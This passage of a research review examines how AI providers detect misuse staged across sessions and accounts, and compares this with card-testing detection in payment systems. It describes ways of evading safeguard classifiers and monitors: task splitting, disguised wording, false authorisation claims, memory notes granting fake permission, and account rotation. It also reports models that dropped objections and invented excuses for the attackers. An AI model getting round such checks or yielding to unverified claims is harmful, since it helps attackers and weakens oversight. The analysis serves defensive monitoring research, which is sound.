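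Kireyev's results add to this concern, because if refusals depend partly on luck, so does a suspicious record. Refusal rates can also change quickly. In one large sample of risky prompts to a GPT-4 model, the rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. A monitor that flagged every refusal would have flagged about three times the share of conversations in March as in November. Because misuse is rare, even a rule that required several refusals would probably flag mostly honest people.

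Researchers could account for both concerns by giving each case two labels, one for whether harm occurred and one for whether the user was trying to cause it. They would then need to follow accounts for weeks, including those of users who probe and later misuse the model, users who probe out of curiosity, and users who run into refusals by accident. A good monitor would give early warning of the first group and rarely flag the other two.

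WildChat could support a rough version of this test, because it records the time of each conversation and an anonymised form of the user's network address. In Kireyev's largest sample, 93% of 36,410 conversations came from addresses that appeared more than once. But many people on research sites like these test models for fun, so probing there may be a much weaker sign of bad intentions than on an ordinary AI service.

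## Reports from deployed AI services

Unlike researchers who design an experiment, companies that run AI services don't know in advance which requests belong to an attack, and they can report only the misuse they eventually notice. Their reports confirm that people split tasks, rotate accounts and test safeguards on real services, and that companies can catch some of them by gathering evidence over time. But companies often discover a campaign weeks after it starts, and in Anthropic's published cases, investigators seem to discover misuse more often than automatic flags do.

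### What the providers' monitors read

One of the best-documented safeguards is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses of the previous system, which read requests and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a long piece of code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The new system reads each answer alongside the request, which makes such disguises much easier to recognise.

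Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system that screens exchanges while the model is writing. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores is too high. The paper reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation.

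Scattering a question through code is a form of splitting, but the model reassembles the pieces within one conversation, where the classifier can check the result. If someone collects the pieces over several days and assembles them outside the service, the classifier has no assembled result to check.

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology, and one that uses more compute then examines the content identified as biology. A biology student presumably sets off the first stage constantly, but this only uses more compute. A topic filter could have an advantage in detecting staged misuse, because the pieces of a split biology task are usually still about biology. A provider could keep a record of them even if each piece looks harmless.

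Providers need other systems to judge an account's history, such as the one OpenAI uses to combine safety signals across conversations. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI has also added monitoring for this model that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

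Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company looks for proxy services, which resell access to its models through large numbers of accounts. Anthropic searches account metadata for irregular activity and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. If an account appears to resell access or to operate from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, the company can demand proof of identity and ban the account if none is provided. This is a step-up check triggered by the account's behaviour, regardless of the content of its latest request.

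### Published error rates

Throughout December 2025, Anthropic tested the new classifier system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all queries. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the queries it received.

Anthropic presents the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries flagged, which could include some harmful ones. The difference barely affects the false positive rate, which can't be much above 0.05% under either definition, but it does affect precision. Under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, if one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every one, a fifth of its flags would be correct.

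The false flags probably fall mostly on people who work in biology and chemistry. Users of the newer Claude Fable 5 have noticed something similar, and the blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sends users to a weaker model.

Recall is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful queries the real traffic contained. Anthropic instead paid people to try to make the system answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. At the older rate, they would have expected about four and had a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none, so the improvement is likely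 but not certain. Skilled testers outside the paid programme broke an intermediate version completely, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The tests also suggest how memory of past attempts could support a classifier. The one successful attack took 30 hours to find. On a real service, a provider that reviewed the failed attempts from those hours might close the account before the attacker succeeded.

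### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

The best-known case of task splitting on a real service is a campaign Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

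The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The software tracked the attack and combined the results from many sessions, so no copy needed to be told the attack's purpose. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

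Brown and colleagues treat the campaign as a case where detection required combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's own account is vaguer, attributing the detection only to the "sustained nature of the attack". Investigators must have linked accounts during the ten days after detection, when they mapped the operation and banned accounts as they found them. But the first alarm may have come from something simpler, such as the volume of requests from one account. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could do by hand.

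A slower attacker would have been less conspicuous. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign ran before it was noticed, only that the false story about defensive testing hid it long enough for it to get started. Afterwards the company began prototyping early detection systems for autonomous attacks and developing new ways to investigate distributed ones, which suggests that its existing tools were not designed for this kind of campaign.

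### Split work in later cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose the most notable and novel cases, so the cases don't show how common each technique is.

The case of an Iranian operator who built spyware and phishing pages offers the most direct comparison between open and split requests. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but refused less consistently when the operator broke the work into ordinary web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic does not give a refusal rate for these tasks, so the size of the difference is unknown, but its direction agrees with the experiments on split tasks.

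A group in Yemen also used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed the goal. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. It also built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so banning its accounts could not stop it from using the toolkit.

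Sometimes a user hides their purpose in most requests but states it in a few. A buyer for Russian defence customers asked Claude for price enquiries, supplier searches and tender documents, which Anthropic describes as individually mundane requests. The same person had Claude write briefings to a director that openly described how to get around European trade controls. A stateless monitor might flag a briefing but would assess the next price enquiry on its own. A monitor that kept an account's most suspicious requests, like the one Brown and colleagues tested in 2025, could assess the enquiry together with the briefing.

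Other operations leave no such document. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 of these characters, who talked to at least 25,000 users. The company's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the fraud or how it made money, so a monitor could read every conversation correctly and still miss it. Only someone who looked at the traffic as a whole could see the scale, about 2.4 million messages in two weeks.

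Several operators reworded requests that Claude had refused. One, working for local Chinese security services, asked for a weekly report on people likely to cause unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. The builder of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia also negotiated milder wording after refusals and went on building the same system. In these cases, the refused requests were early warnings, although some benchmarks would label a refused attempt as harmless.

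### How Anthropic found these operations

Anthropic describes 15 cases in its chapters on influence operations and conventional weapons. It says nine were found through internal investigations, two through internal detections and two through outside tips, and doesn't say how the other two were found. It doesn't define "investigations" or "detections", but presumably the first are staff searches for a particular kind of misuse and the second are automatic flags. One tip came from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the other from OpenAI, which had seen someone return to misuse its own service.

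These numbers probably exaggerate the importance of investigators, because a report on notable cases leaves out routine misuse that a classifier stopped at once. Still, automatic monitoring seems to miss much of what investigators later find. Investigators also have to sort through a lot of innocent work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

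For operations with some form of staging, Anthropic disclosed the following:

| Operation | How the operators staged it | How Anthropic found it | What is known about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket and missile software, Yemen | Work split across sessions | Internal investigation | The group had already fired a test rocket |
| Spyware and phishing pages, Iran | Fragments, and accounts in 16 one-person organisations | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
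| Fake news, Bangladesh | 29 accounts used in rotation | Internal investigation | The operator had made at least 300 false stories |
| Attacks on European political groups | Stolen access keys used in rotation | Not disclosed | The campaign ran for a month |
| Data theft and extortion | A key stolen from a victim | Not disclosed | The attacker used the key for about three weeks |
| Covert copying of Claude's reasoning | Over 12,000 test requests before a larger attack | Not disclosed | The larger attack had begun |
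| Covert platform for virus researchers | Resold access, and refused requests sent to another model | Classifier block, then an investigation | The operator returned within days of the ban |

The Bangladeshi operator should have been among the easier ones to catch. Its program requested batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude, always in the same format. The total output amounts to at least 100 batches, or three to four per account if the operator used all 29 accounts equally. That is very little evidence for a monitor that checks one account at a time, but a monitor that groups requests across accounts is best at detecting identically formatted batches.

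A few dates elsewhere in the report help bound how long Anthropic took to stop two operations. On 11 September 2025, a network of about 70 fake news sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes, which Anthropic lists as a sign of coordination. The report covers operations disrupted from December onwards, so the network apparently kept its access for at least 11 more weeks. Anthropic still calls this an early disruption because the sites had not yet attracted a real audience. In the other case, a Russian team began work on software for armed drones in mid-May 2026, so Anthropic must have stopped it within three and a half months. Eight of the team's nine known accounts did only ordinary freelance work.

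A delay of several weeks can be acceptable when a project takes months to do any harm, but it is far too long for computer intrusions. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Reviewing every account once a day would be too slow to protect that victim, though it could protect the next one.

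### Testing safeguards and going elsewhere

The clearest example of testing before a larger attack comes from an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning. Labs can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The full reasoning behind the answers, which Anthropic tries to withhold, is especially useful for this. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger attack.

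Thousands of rejected requests are about as visible as testing can be, unless the sender spreads them thinly over many accounts. Yet Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed the test before the main attack, so the case doesn't show that monitoring such tests gives a useful warning. Every request was also a real attempt, not low-stakes probing. None of the cases clearly shows a user who first learned a safeguard's limits through harmless requests. That could mean that few people do this, or that nobody can recognise it afterwards.

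Misusers can also use what they learn about a safeguard to avoid it instead of defeating it. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed to make a virus more transmissible. The classifier had stopped all the related exchanges, but Anthropic opened an investigation because the work was planned for a military institute. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer knew that Claude refused some of the scientists' requests and automatically sent those to a competitor's model. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm.

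This kind of routing makes misuse harder to detect for a monitor that follows accounts. The requests that would look worst go elsewhere, so the account's history looks much cleaner than the user's actual work. After the ban, the developer added a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude by mistake. The platform's customers also kept using Claude through partners whose contracts allowed no data storage, so Anthropic had little to review there.

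Other users moved to models with weaker protection. When Claude Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled their results, employees of the Chinese company Zhipu switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers blocked this work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. The safeguard did not end the project, but it reduced what the researcher gained.

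### Logs from attackers' machines

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, reported on a large collection of prompt logs it had recovered from attackers. AI programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these logs on the user's computer. Talos concluded that the safeguards "did not provide much protection".

Attackers needed little ingenuity. One of the most common methods was to claim to own the targeted equipment, and in many cases the model accepted this without proof. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a programme that pays for reports of security flaws. Talos also found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was effective. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, mentions only splitting,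 but Talos presents it as one of several methods and gives no counts for any of them.

The most developed example of splitting was a toolkit called Hephaestus. Its makers divided an intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow role, and wrote 15 separate sets of instructions for its stages. They used neutral verbs instead of ones that sounded like an attack. The operators broke into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that a model had refused.

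In other logs, models objected, but sometimes too late. One man said he wanted to test his home network's protection against floods of traffic, and the model wrote the software. His later requests for changes revealed that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and the model began to resist, but by then he had a basic working tool. A monitor rereading the whole conversation would have faced the same problem, because the early requests fitted his story.

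A false claim can also undo a correct judgement. When asked to help with a bulk email operation, a model called the plan close to phishing. The operator then said that the recipients were former users of his own website, and the model dropped its objection and invented an explanation for evidence that contradicted him. Another attacker saved a note in the model's permanent memory saying that every target was approved in advance, so each new session began with this false permission. The attacker could therefore rely on memory across sessions, which a stateless monitor lacks.

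Talos's logs also show one model firmly refusing to attack a live website without written authorisation and to make a fake personnel form for collecting passwords. But in other conversations with the same user, a short claim such as "my own server" was enough to get help with password attacks. This problem may persist in newer models, as Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

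The study gives a one-sided picture of safeguards, though. A log on an attacker's computer shows whether the model refused, but not whether the provider's later review flagged the account. An attacker whose requests all went through may have lost the account days later. The sample is also limited to attackers who left logs where Talos could get them, so it may contain too few careful attackers and too few who gave up after early refusals.

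Talos and Anthropic could together make a rough estimate of the share of misusers a provider misses, which neither can do alone. Suppose Talos found 40 attackers who had used one provider's models, and the provider had already banned 10 of them. The provider's recall for attackers of that kind would be about 25%. This estimate would probably be too high, since attackers careless enough to leave their logs behind are presumably also easier for the provider to catch. It would still be a better measure than a count of bans, which can rise because misuse has grown or because detection has improved.

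### Stolen and resold accounts

Monitoring an account's history works best when only one person uses the account, but a growing trade in access to AI models undermines that assumption. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes people who sell access to leading models at discounts of up to 90%. Some hijack other people's accounts. Malicious software on a victim's computer copies session tokens, which keep a user logged in, and API keys, which let programs use a service without a person signing in. A thief with a valid session token doesn't have to enter a password or pass a second identity check.

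Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against this kind of theft, but the data is concrete. In August 2026, data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries appeared on Telegram. Okta found that it included thousands of unexpired session tokens for large technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. Victims often learn of a theft from their bills. One software architect received a bill for $25,000, and an organisation's charges reached nearly $1 million before it discovered the fraud.

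In one of Anthropic's cases, a person who attacked European political groups built a tool that found exposed keys, checked that they worked and switched between them. The campaign lasted a month, and the attacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The attacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' rightful owners. Monitoring each key separately would have turned up mostly the owner's legitimate requests, with a small part of the campaign among them. Banning the owner would have punished a victim, and the attacker had other keys to use.

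Resellers can also mix unrelated customers' activity in one account. Kirk describes a service called Poison Claude that collected free trial credits and used them to serve nearly 900 active customers. Anthropic investigated another reseller whose account carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Resale can therefore cause both errors that Sun and colleagues warn about, merging strangers' histories and dividing a real campaign, even if the misuser only wanted a lower price.

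Closing such accounts one by one achieves little. One operation, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, sent almost 3 million exchanges a day at its peak from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore prefers to trace accounts to an organisation before it acts, although the operation can continue in the meantime.

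The same trade also leaves evidence outside the content of requests. Over one month, Okta recorded more than 105,000 attempts to sign up for free trials of an AI video service from only 251 network addresses, an average of over 400 each. Counting attempts per address would expose sign-ups like these. Owners of API keys can set spending limits and restrict a key to known addresses, which makes a stolen key less useful. Proxy services also open accounts with fake or stolen payment cards, so a bank or card network may have evidence about a misuser before the AI company receives any requests from them.

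## How payment systems detect card testing and fraud

Card testing is a well-documented form of probing before a larger crime. A thief makes a small charge on a stolen card to see whether the bank approves it, then uses or sells the card if it works. A single small charge rarely looks suspicious, so payment companies detect tests mainly by counting and comparing charges. But each company handles only some of a thief's charges, and its chances of spotting the thief depend on how many of those it can connect.

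### Why thieves test cards and what the tests leave behind

Someone who buys a list of stolen card details doesn't know which cards still work, because some have expired and banks have cancelled others. Thieves therefore run programs that try each card by making a small payment or saving the card on a website, according to the payment processor Stripe. They can then sell the working cards to people who make larger purchases. The supply of stolen details seems to be growing. The New Statesman's *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026) reports that the card network Visa recorded a rise of more than 1,200% in card details recovered from data breaches in the first half of 2026, though better searching could explain part of the rise.

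A tester doesn't know in advance which cards work, so a run of tests produces many declined charges. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* tells merchants to look for a jump in failed payments and for small payments with nonsensical customer names. According to Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023), test charges are often below $10, and the tested cards often share their opening digits, which identify the issuing bank. Testers can also use the check that a website runs before saving a card. This check usually doesn't appear on the cardholder's statement, so the cardholder can't report it and the merchant or the processor has to notice it.

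Visa also monitors for enumeration, in which fraudsters try many possible card details to find valid ones. Its statistics generally combine this guessing with tests of stolen cards.

The larger fraud can follow within days or after more than a year. Visa (2025) reports that accounts affected by enumeration have 22 times the fraud rate of other accounts. Among affected accounts that later suffered fraud, 33% had the first case within five days of the approved test. In an earlier announcement, Visa (2024) gave 33% as the share of all affected accounts, a much stronger claim. The newer wording is more precise and probably correct.

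Some thieves hold card data for a year or more after testing it. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) examined card data from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85% to 93% of the accounts to enumeration at least 12 months earlier. A bank that closely watched these accounts for only a few weeks after testing would have missed what happened to them later.

These figures all come from companies, and even a 22-fold risk doesn't mean that most tested cards will be used for fraud. If 0.5% of ordinary accounts had a fraud in a given year, 11% of accounts with tested cards would. If a bank replaced every tested card, about nine in ten of them would not have been misused that year.

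### One charge from merchant to bank

*Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, Arief and colleagues, 2017) describes how online card payments work. When someone buys a $6.20 paperback from an online bookshop, the bookshop chooses which card details to ask for and sends them to a payment processor. The processor passes the request to a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which passes it to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the charge, and the bookshop typically has the answer within two seconds. The money reaches the bookshop's own bank later.

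| | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The visit to its website, the device, the order and its own past customers | Ask for more card details, limit attempts or refuse the order |
| Payment processor | Attempts at all the merchants it serves, and any device data they send | Limit, score or block attempts before they reach the network |
| Card network | Requests on its cards from many processors and merchants | Score requests, warn banks, block coordinated attacks and set rules for merchants |
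| Issuing bank | The cardholder's balance, address and usual spending | Approve or decline, demand extra proof of identity, or replace the card |

Shopify, which hosts online shops and processes payments for many of them, argues that card networks get involved too late, when they can see the final payment request but not how the shopper reached the checkout or behaved on the way. Shopify has its own detection system to promote, but card networks do have this limitation. A merchant, by contrast, can watch the whole visit but doesn't know if a charge to the same card failed at another shop a minute earlier.

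### Counting charges with velocity rules

The simplest way to detect card testing is a velocity rule, which counts events per card, device or merchant within a time window and triggers a response when the count reaches a limit. Suppose the bookshop and a small charity use the same processor, and these eight charges arrive in ten minutes. The last column shows how the banks would respond if nobody intervened.

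| Time | Card | Merchant | Device | Amount | Bank's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:02 | A | Bookshop | 1 | $4.50 | Declined |
| 19:03 | B | Bookshop | 1 | $6.20 | Approved |
| 19:05 | C | Bookshop | 2 | $3.80 | Declined |
| 19:06 | D | Charity | 1 | $5.00 | Declined |
| 19:08 | E | Bookshop | 2 | $7.10 | Declined |
| 19:09 | F | Charity | 1 | $5.00 | Approved |
| 19:11 | G | Bookshop | 1 | $4.90 | Declined |
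| 19:12 | H | Bookshop | 2 | $5.40 | Declined |

Each charge looks normal on its own. People buy cheap books and give $5 to charity, and banks decline some legitimate charges because the customer mistyped a date. Counting charges per card reveals nothing unusual, because each card appears only once. But device 1 used five cards, and the bookshop had five failed charges in a period when it might normally have none.

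Suppose the processor refuses any device that tries a fourth card within an hour. Device 1 reaches that limit with card F, so the processor can refuse the charge before the bank confirms that the card works. This rule wouldn't have worked for the bookshop, because it saw only three of the device's cards. Device 2 never reaches the limit. A second rule, which counts failed charges per merchant, could respond after the fifth failure, at 19:12, by showing the next customer a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs.

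The charge on card B still went through because the count was below the limit at 19:03. Its bank saw only an ordinary $6.20 purchase. But once device 1 reaches the limit, the processor can review the device's earlier charges and warn the bank about card B before anyone makes a larger purchase with it.

Honest activity can also trigger these rules. A public library's computer may handle a dozen people's cards in an afternoon, and a television appeal can bring a charity thousands of small donations. Stripe warns that a business retrying many failed subscription payments at once can look like a card tester. It suggests letting the first attempt from a network address through without a CAPTCHA and requiring one for further attempts over the next few hours, a mild response that fits such cases.

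Attackers can also easily stay under fixed limits. Visa reports that they now spread their tests across merchants around the world and make only a few at each. Lowering every merchant's limit enough to catch these tests would disturb many honest customers.

### Comparing a charge with past spending

A velocity rule uses one count at a time, whereas a statistical model can weigh many signals together. Raw account histories are awkward inputs for such a model because one customer may make three payments in a month and another 300, at very different kinds of shop. Fraud teams therefore convert each history into a fixed set of summaries, a method called transaction aggregation. For a new charge, the summaries might include the number of payments on the card in the past day, their total value, and the average amount spent at similar shops.

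The period over which a system summarizes payments strongly affects which fraud it can detect. Suppose a cardholder normally makes two payments a day but makes seven today. The one-day total is 3.5 times the usual number, while the 30-day total is 65 instead of 60, an increase of about 8% that could easily be chance. However, a system using only one-day summaries would miss a thief who makes one extra payment every few days. Calculating summaries over several periods can cover both cases, though this takes more data and computation.

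Simple totals also leave out the order of events. Three small charges followed by a $600 purchase produce the same total as the same charges in reverse, but only the first sequence looks like a test followed by a theft. Totals are still useful when nobody knows exactly which charges were fraudulent, because a fraud team can label a whole day's activity instead.

In peer group analysis, a system looks for accounts that have started to behave very differently from similar ones, rather than comparing each account only with its own past. *Plastic card fraud detection using peer group analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to payment cards. It can prevent false alarms in December, when a cardholder's spending may double but similar customers' spending does too. The method doesn't need examples of known fraud, which helps because such examples are slow to arrive and often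 incomplete.

### From a risk score to a decision

A learned risk score combines these signals into one number. A company trains a model on past charges labelled as fraudulent or honest, and the model estimates how closely each new charge resembles the fraudulent ones. Visa offers banks a score from 1 to 99 for the risk that an online payment is part of an enumeration attack, and describes scores up to 29 as low risk and scores of 95 or more as very high risk. These scores rank charges, so a score of 70 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of an attack.

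The bank or merchant then sets thresholds. A bank might approve charges that score below 50, require a step-up check from 50 to 94, and decline anything higher. In a common step-up check called 3D Secure, the issuing bank can ask for a password or other proof before it approves an online payment. Human review suits a merchant that can hold a parcel for an hour, but it is too slow for most payments. Visa reports that Decision Manager, its system for merchants, resolves 98.83% of transactions automatically, which would leave 11,700 in every million for people or some other process.

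Setting a threshold for card tests is difficult because each test involves so little money. Suppose a $5 charge has a 30% chance of being a test, and turning away an honest customer costs the merchant $10. Approving the charge costs an average of $1.50 and refusing it costs $7, so a merchant that considers only this sale should approve it. But if each confirmed card leads to an average of $100 in later fraud, approval costs a further $30 on average, which makes refusal or a cheap step-up check clearly better.

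The merchant may ignore that $30, because the later fraud usually happens at another shop. But it has its own reasons to stop tests. Stripe says that merchants pay a fee for each attempt and that a flood of tests can bankrupt a small business within hours. A high rate of declines also makes banks distrust the merchant and refuse some of its honest customers, sometimes long after the tests have stopped.

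Card networks also use their rules to pressure merchants and their banks to limit card testing. Under a programme that took effect in June 2025, Visa (2025) requires merchants' banks to keep merchants within limits on enumeration. A merchant exceeds the limits only if enumeration makes up at least 20% of its authorisation requests and amounts to at least 300,000 requests in a month. A small shop could therefore stay within the limits even if nearly all its traffic came from card testers.

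### Late and missing labels

To train a risk model or check its accuracy, a company needs to know which past charges were fraudulent. It learns this mainly from chargebacks, which are reversals that happen when cardholders dispute payments. The cardholder has to notice the charge and the bank then has to process the complaint, so a chargeback often arrives weeks or months after the payment. A model trained on last week's charges would therefore treat many fraudulent payments as legitimate.

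Card tests are especially hard to label this way. Many people don't notice a $3 charge or don't bother to dispute it, and a failed charge leaves nothing to dispute. The card networks provided no labels for card testing either, so when Stripe wanted to build a model that could recognise individual tests, it had to develop its own method of deciding which past transactions were tests. Any systematic mistake in that method could affect both the model and the measurement of its performance.

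A declined charge never produces a chargeback, whether it came from a thief or an honest customer. If a payment system links a certain type of email address to fraud without good reason, it will keep declining those customers and never receive evidence that it was wrong.

A company can estimate how many of its declines are mistakes by approving a small random sample of the charges it would normally decline. If it approves 100 out of 10,000 such charges and 30 of them produce no chargeback after several months, roughly 30% of its declines may be mistakes. This estimate is unreliable for card testing, because an undisputed charge may still have been a test. The experiment also helps thieves, who learn from each approved test that the card works.

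Later events can supply some of the missing labels. A bank may discover that ten cards with unrelated frauds had all been used for a small payment at the same website in the same week. Stolen data found on criminal markets can also help, as when Visa compared marketplace data with older attacks. This evidence can improve the next version of a model, but it arrives too late to stop the original test.

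### Attempts spread over many merchants

Ali and colleagues tested what happens when invalid attempts on one card are spread over many merchants. They used only their own cards, including seven from Visa, and examined the payment pages of 389 of the world's most visited commercial websites. Mastercard's network detected the activity after fewer than ten attempts, even though they came through different websites. But on the Visa cards, the researchers made more than 11,000 attempts in one part of the study without hitting a central limit or triggering an alarm.

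The result for Visa cards was the same whichever bank had issued them, so the difference between Visa and Mastercard probably came from their networks. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mastercard could detect the pattern because its network was integrated worldwide. They inferred this without access to either network's internal systems.

Most of the merchants had velocity rules, and 276 of the 389 allowed between six and ten attempts. Each of these limits is sensible for one merchant, but nobody enforced a total across merchants. If 300 merchants each allow ten attempts on a card, the card can receive 3,000 attempts without exceeding any merchant's limit. Processors had the same weakness, because each could count only the attempts at merchants it served.

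Ali and colleagues found 47 websites that were protected because they used 3D Secure, which lets the issuing bank see every request on a card wherever it comes from. Other merchants had a reason to avoid 3D Secure, because adopting it could lose them sales. The paper cites figures showing that up to 43% of customers in the United States and 55% in China abandoned a purchase when the check appeared. Attackers could also move to a merchant that hadn't adopted it.

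After the experiment, the researchers notified Visa and 36 of the affected websites. Four weeks later, 28 of the websites had changed nothing. Of the other eight, six had added delays or velocity rules and two had started asking for an additional card detail. Ali and colleagues conclude that no merchant could solve the problem alone. Either all merchants would have to run the same checks, or someone who can see the whole system would have to count attempts centrally.

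The study describes the networks as they were about a decade ago. According to VentureBeat's *How Visa is using generative AI to battle account fraud attacks*, Visa introduced a system called Visa Account Attack Intelligence in 2019. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2017 test, so there is no independent evidence of how many attempts Visa's network now allows.

### What networks and processors use now

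Bolton and Hand explained in 2002 that publishing a fraud detection technique in detail helps criminals avoid it, and that companies rarely release the data outsiders would need to check results. The figures below therefore come from companies describing their own products.

Visa's system looks for attacks across its whole network. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) says that when the company finds an attack, it notifies the affected merchants or their banks. It can also help block the worst cases, after studying how a block would affect honest customers. In 2024, Visa added a score for individual charges. It says it trained the scoring model on more than 15 billion transactions and that the model scores each charge in about 20 milliseconds, fast enough for the issuing bank to use the score before approving or declining the charge. Visa also says the model has an 85% lower false positive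 rate than other risk models, but doesn't name those models or publish the rates. An 85% reduction could mean a fall from 1% to 0.15% or from 10% to 1.5%, and the second would leave ten times as many honest charges wrongly flagged.

Stripe had to update its defences quickly during a wave of card testing in 2022, when it blocked more than 20 million attempts a day at the peak. Stripe says it cut the time to launch an improved model from a day or two to an hour. It also added dozens of rate limiters, a simpler defence that caps how many requests its systems accept in a short period, and these blocked nearly 40 million tests that year.

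In May 2025, Stripe announced a larger model trained on tens of billions of transactions. The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* explains that the model judges each payment together with recent activity by the same buyer, card, device and merchant. Stripe reported that the model raised its detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%, which matches the interview's figures of 59% before and 97% after. The share of attacks Stripe missed therefore fell from 41% to 3%, but Stripe can count only the attacks it eventually recognises, so the true share missed is probably higher.

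Shopify tries to stop card tests even earlier, by scoring payment attempts before the processor receives them. Its model uses the shopper's behaviour on the website and patterns across millions of merchants. In June 2026, Shopify reported that the model blocked about 90% of card testing attacks on guest checkouts, where customers pay without logging in. It also reported a 13% improvement in banks' approval rate for legitimate payments. This can't apply to every shop, because a merchant whose approval rate was already above about 88% could not improve it by 13%. The gain probably applies to merchants that had lost banks' trust because of earlier attacks.

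Mastercard puts more emphasis on what should happen after a test. Its Threat Intelligence service, launched in October 2025, combines data from its network with information from the security company Recorded Future (Mastercard, 2025). Mastercard says the service can alert issuing banks in real time and decline suspected tests on their behalf. The service has identified more than 7 million test transactions since launch. Stripe blocked nearly three times that number in one day in 2022, so the two companies are evidently counting very different things. Neither total shows what share of tests the company catches.

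Baisden describes five stages in how banks use this information. At the lowest stage, a bank learns about testing only after widespread fraud. At the next, it declines the tests but treats each as a minor incident that is over. More advanced banks replace the card, require step-up checks or monitor it more closely, and then look for patterns across cards and over time. At the highest stage, banks also use information from the whole network to see which types of card the attackers are choosing.

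In Baisden's example, a bank declines small tests on its corporate cards and takes little further action. When it adds Mastercard's data, it finds that the attackers are also testing other types of card, and that some of the tested cards are later involved in attempts to take over customers' accounts. The example illustrates the service and isn't a measured result, but it shows why declining a test may not be enough. The attacker still has the card details and may know more about the cardholder.

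Blocking card tests early can deprive banks of a warning. If Shopify stops a test before it reaches the card network, the merchant avoids another declined charge, but the issuing bank won't know to replace or monitor the card unless Shopify tells it that someone has the customer's card details.

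## Error rates and fraudster adaptation in payment systems

British banks stop about 70% of attempted card fraud by value, and that share has risen over the past decade. But fraud is such a small part of all payments that even a good detector raises many false alarms. Criminals have also repeatedly switched to new methods when banks blocked old ones.
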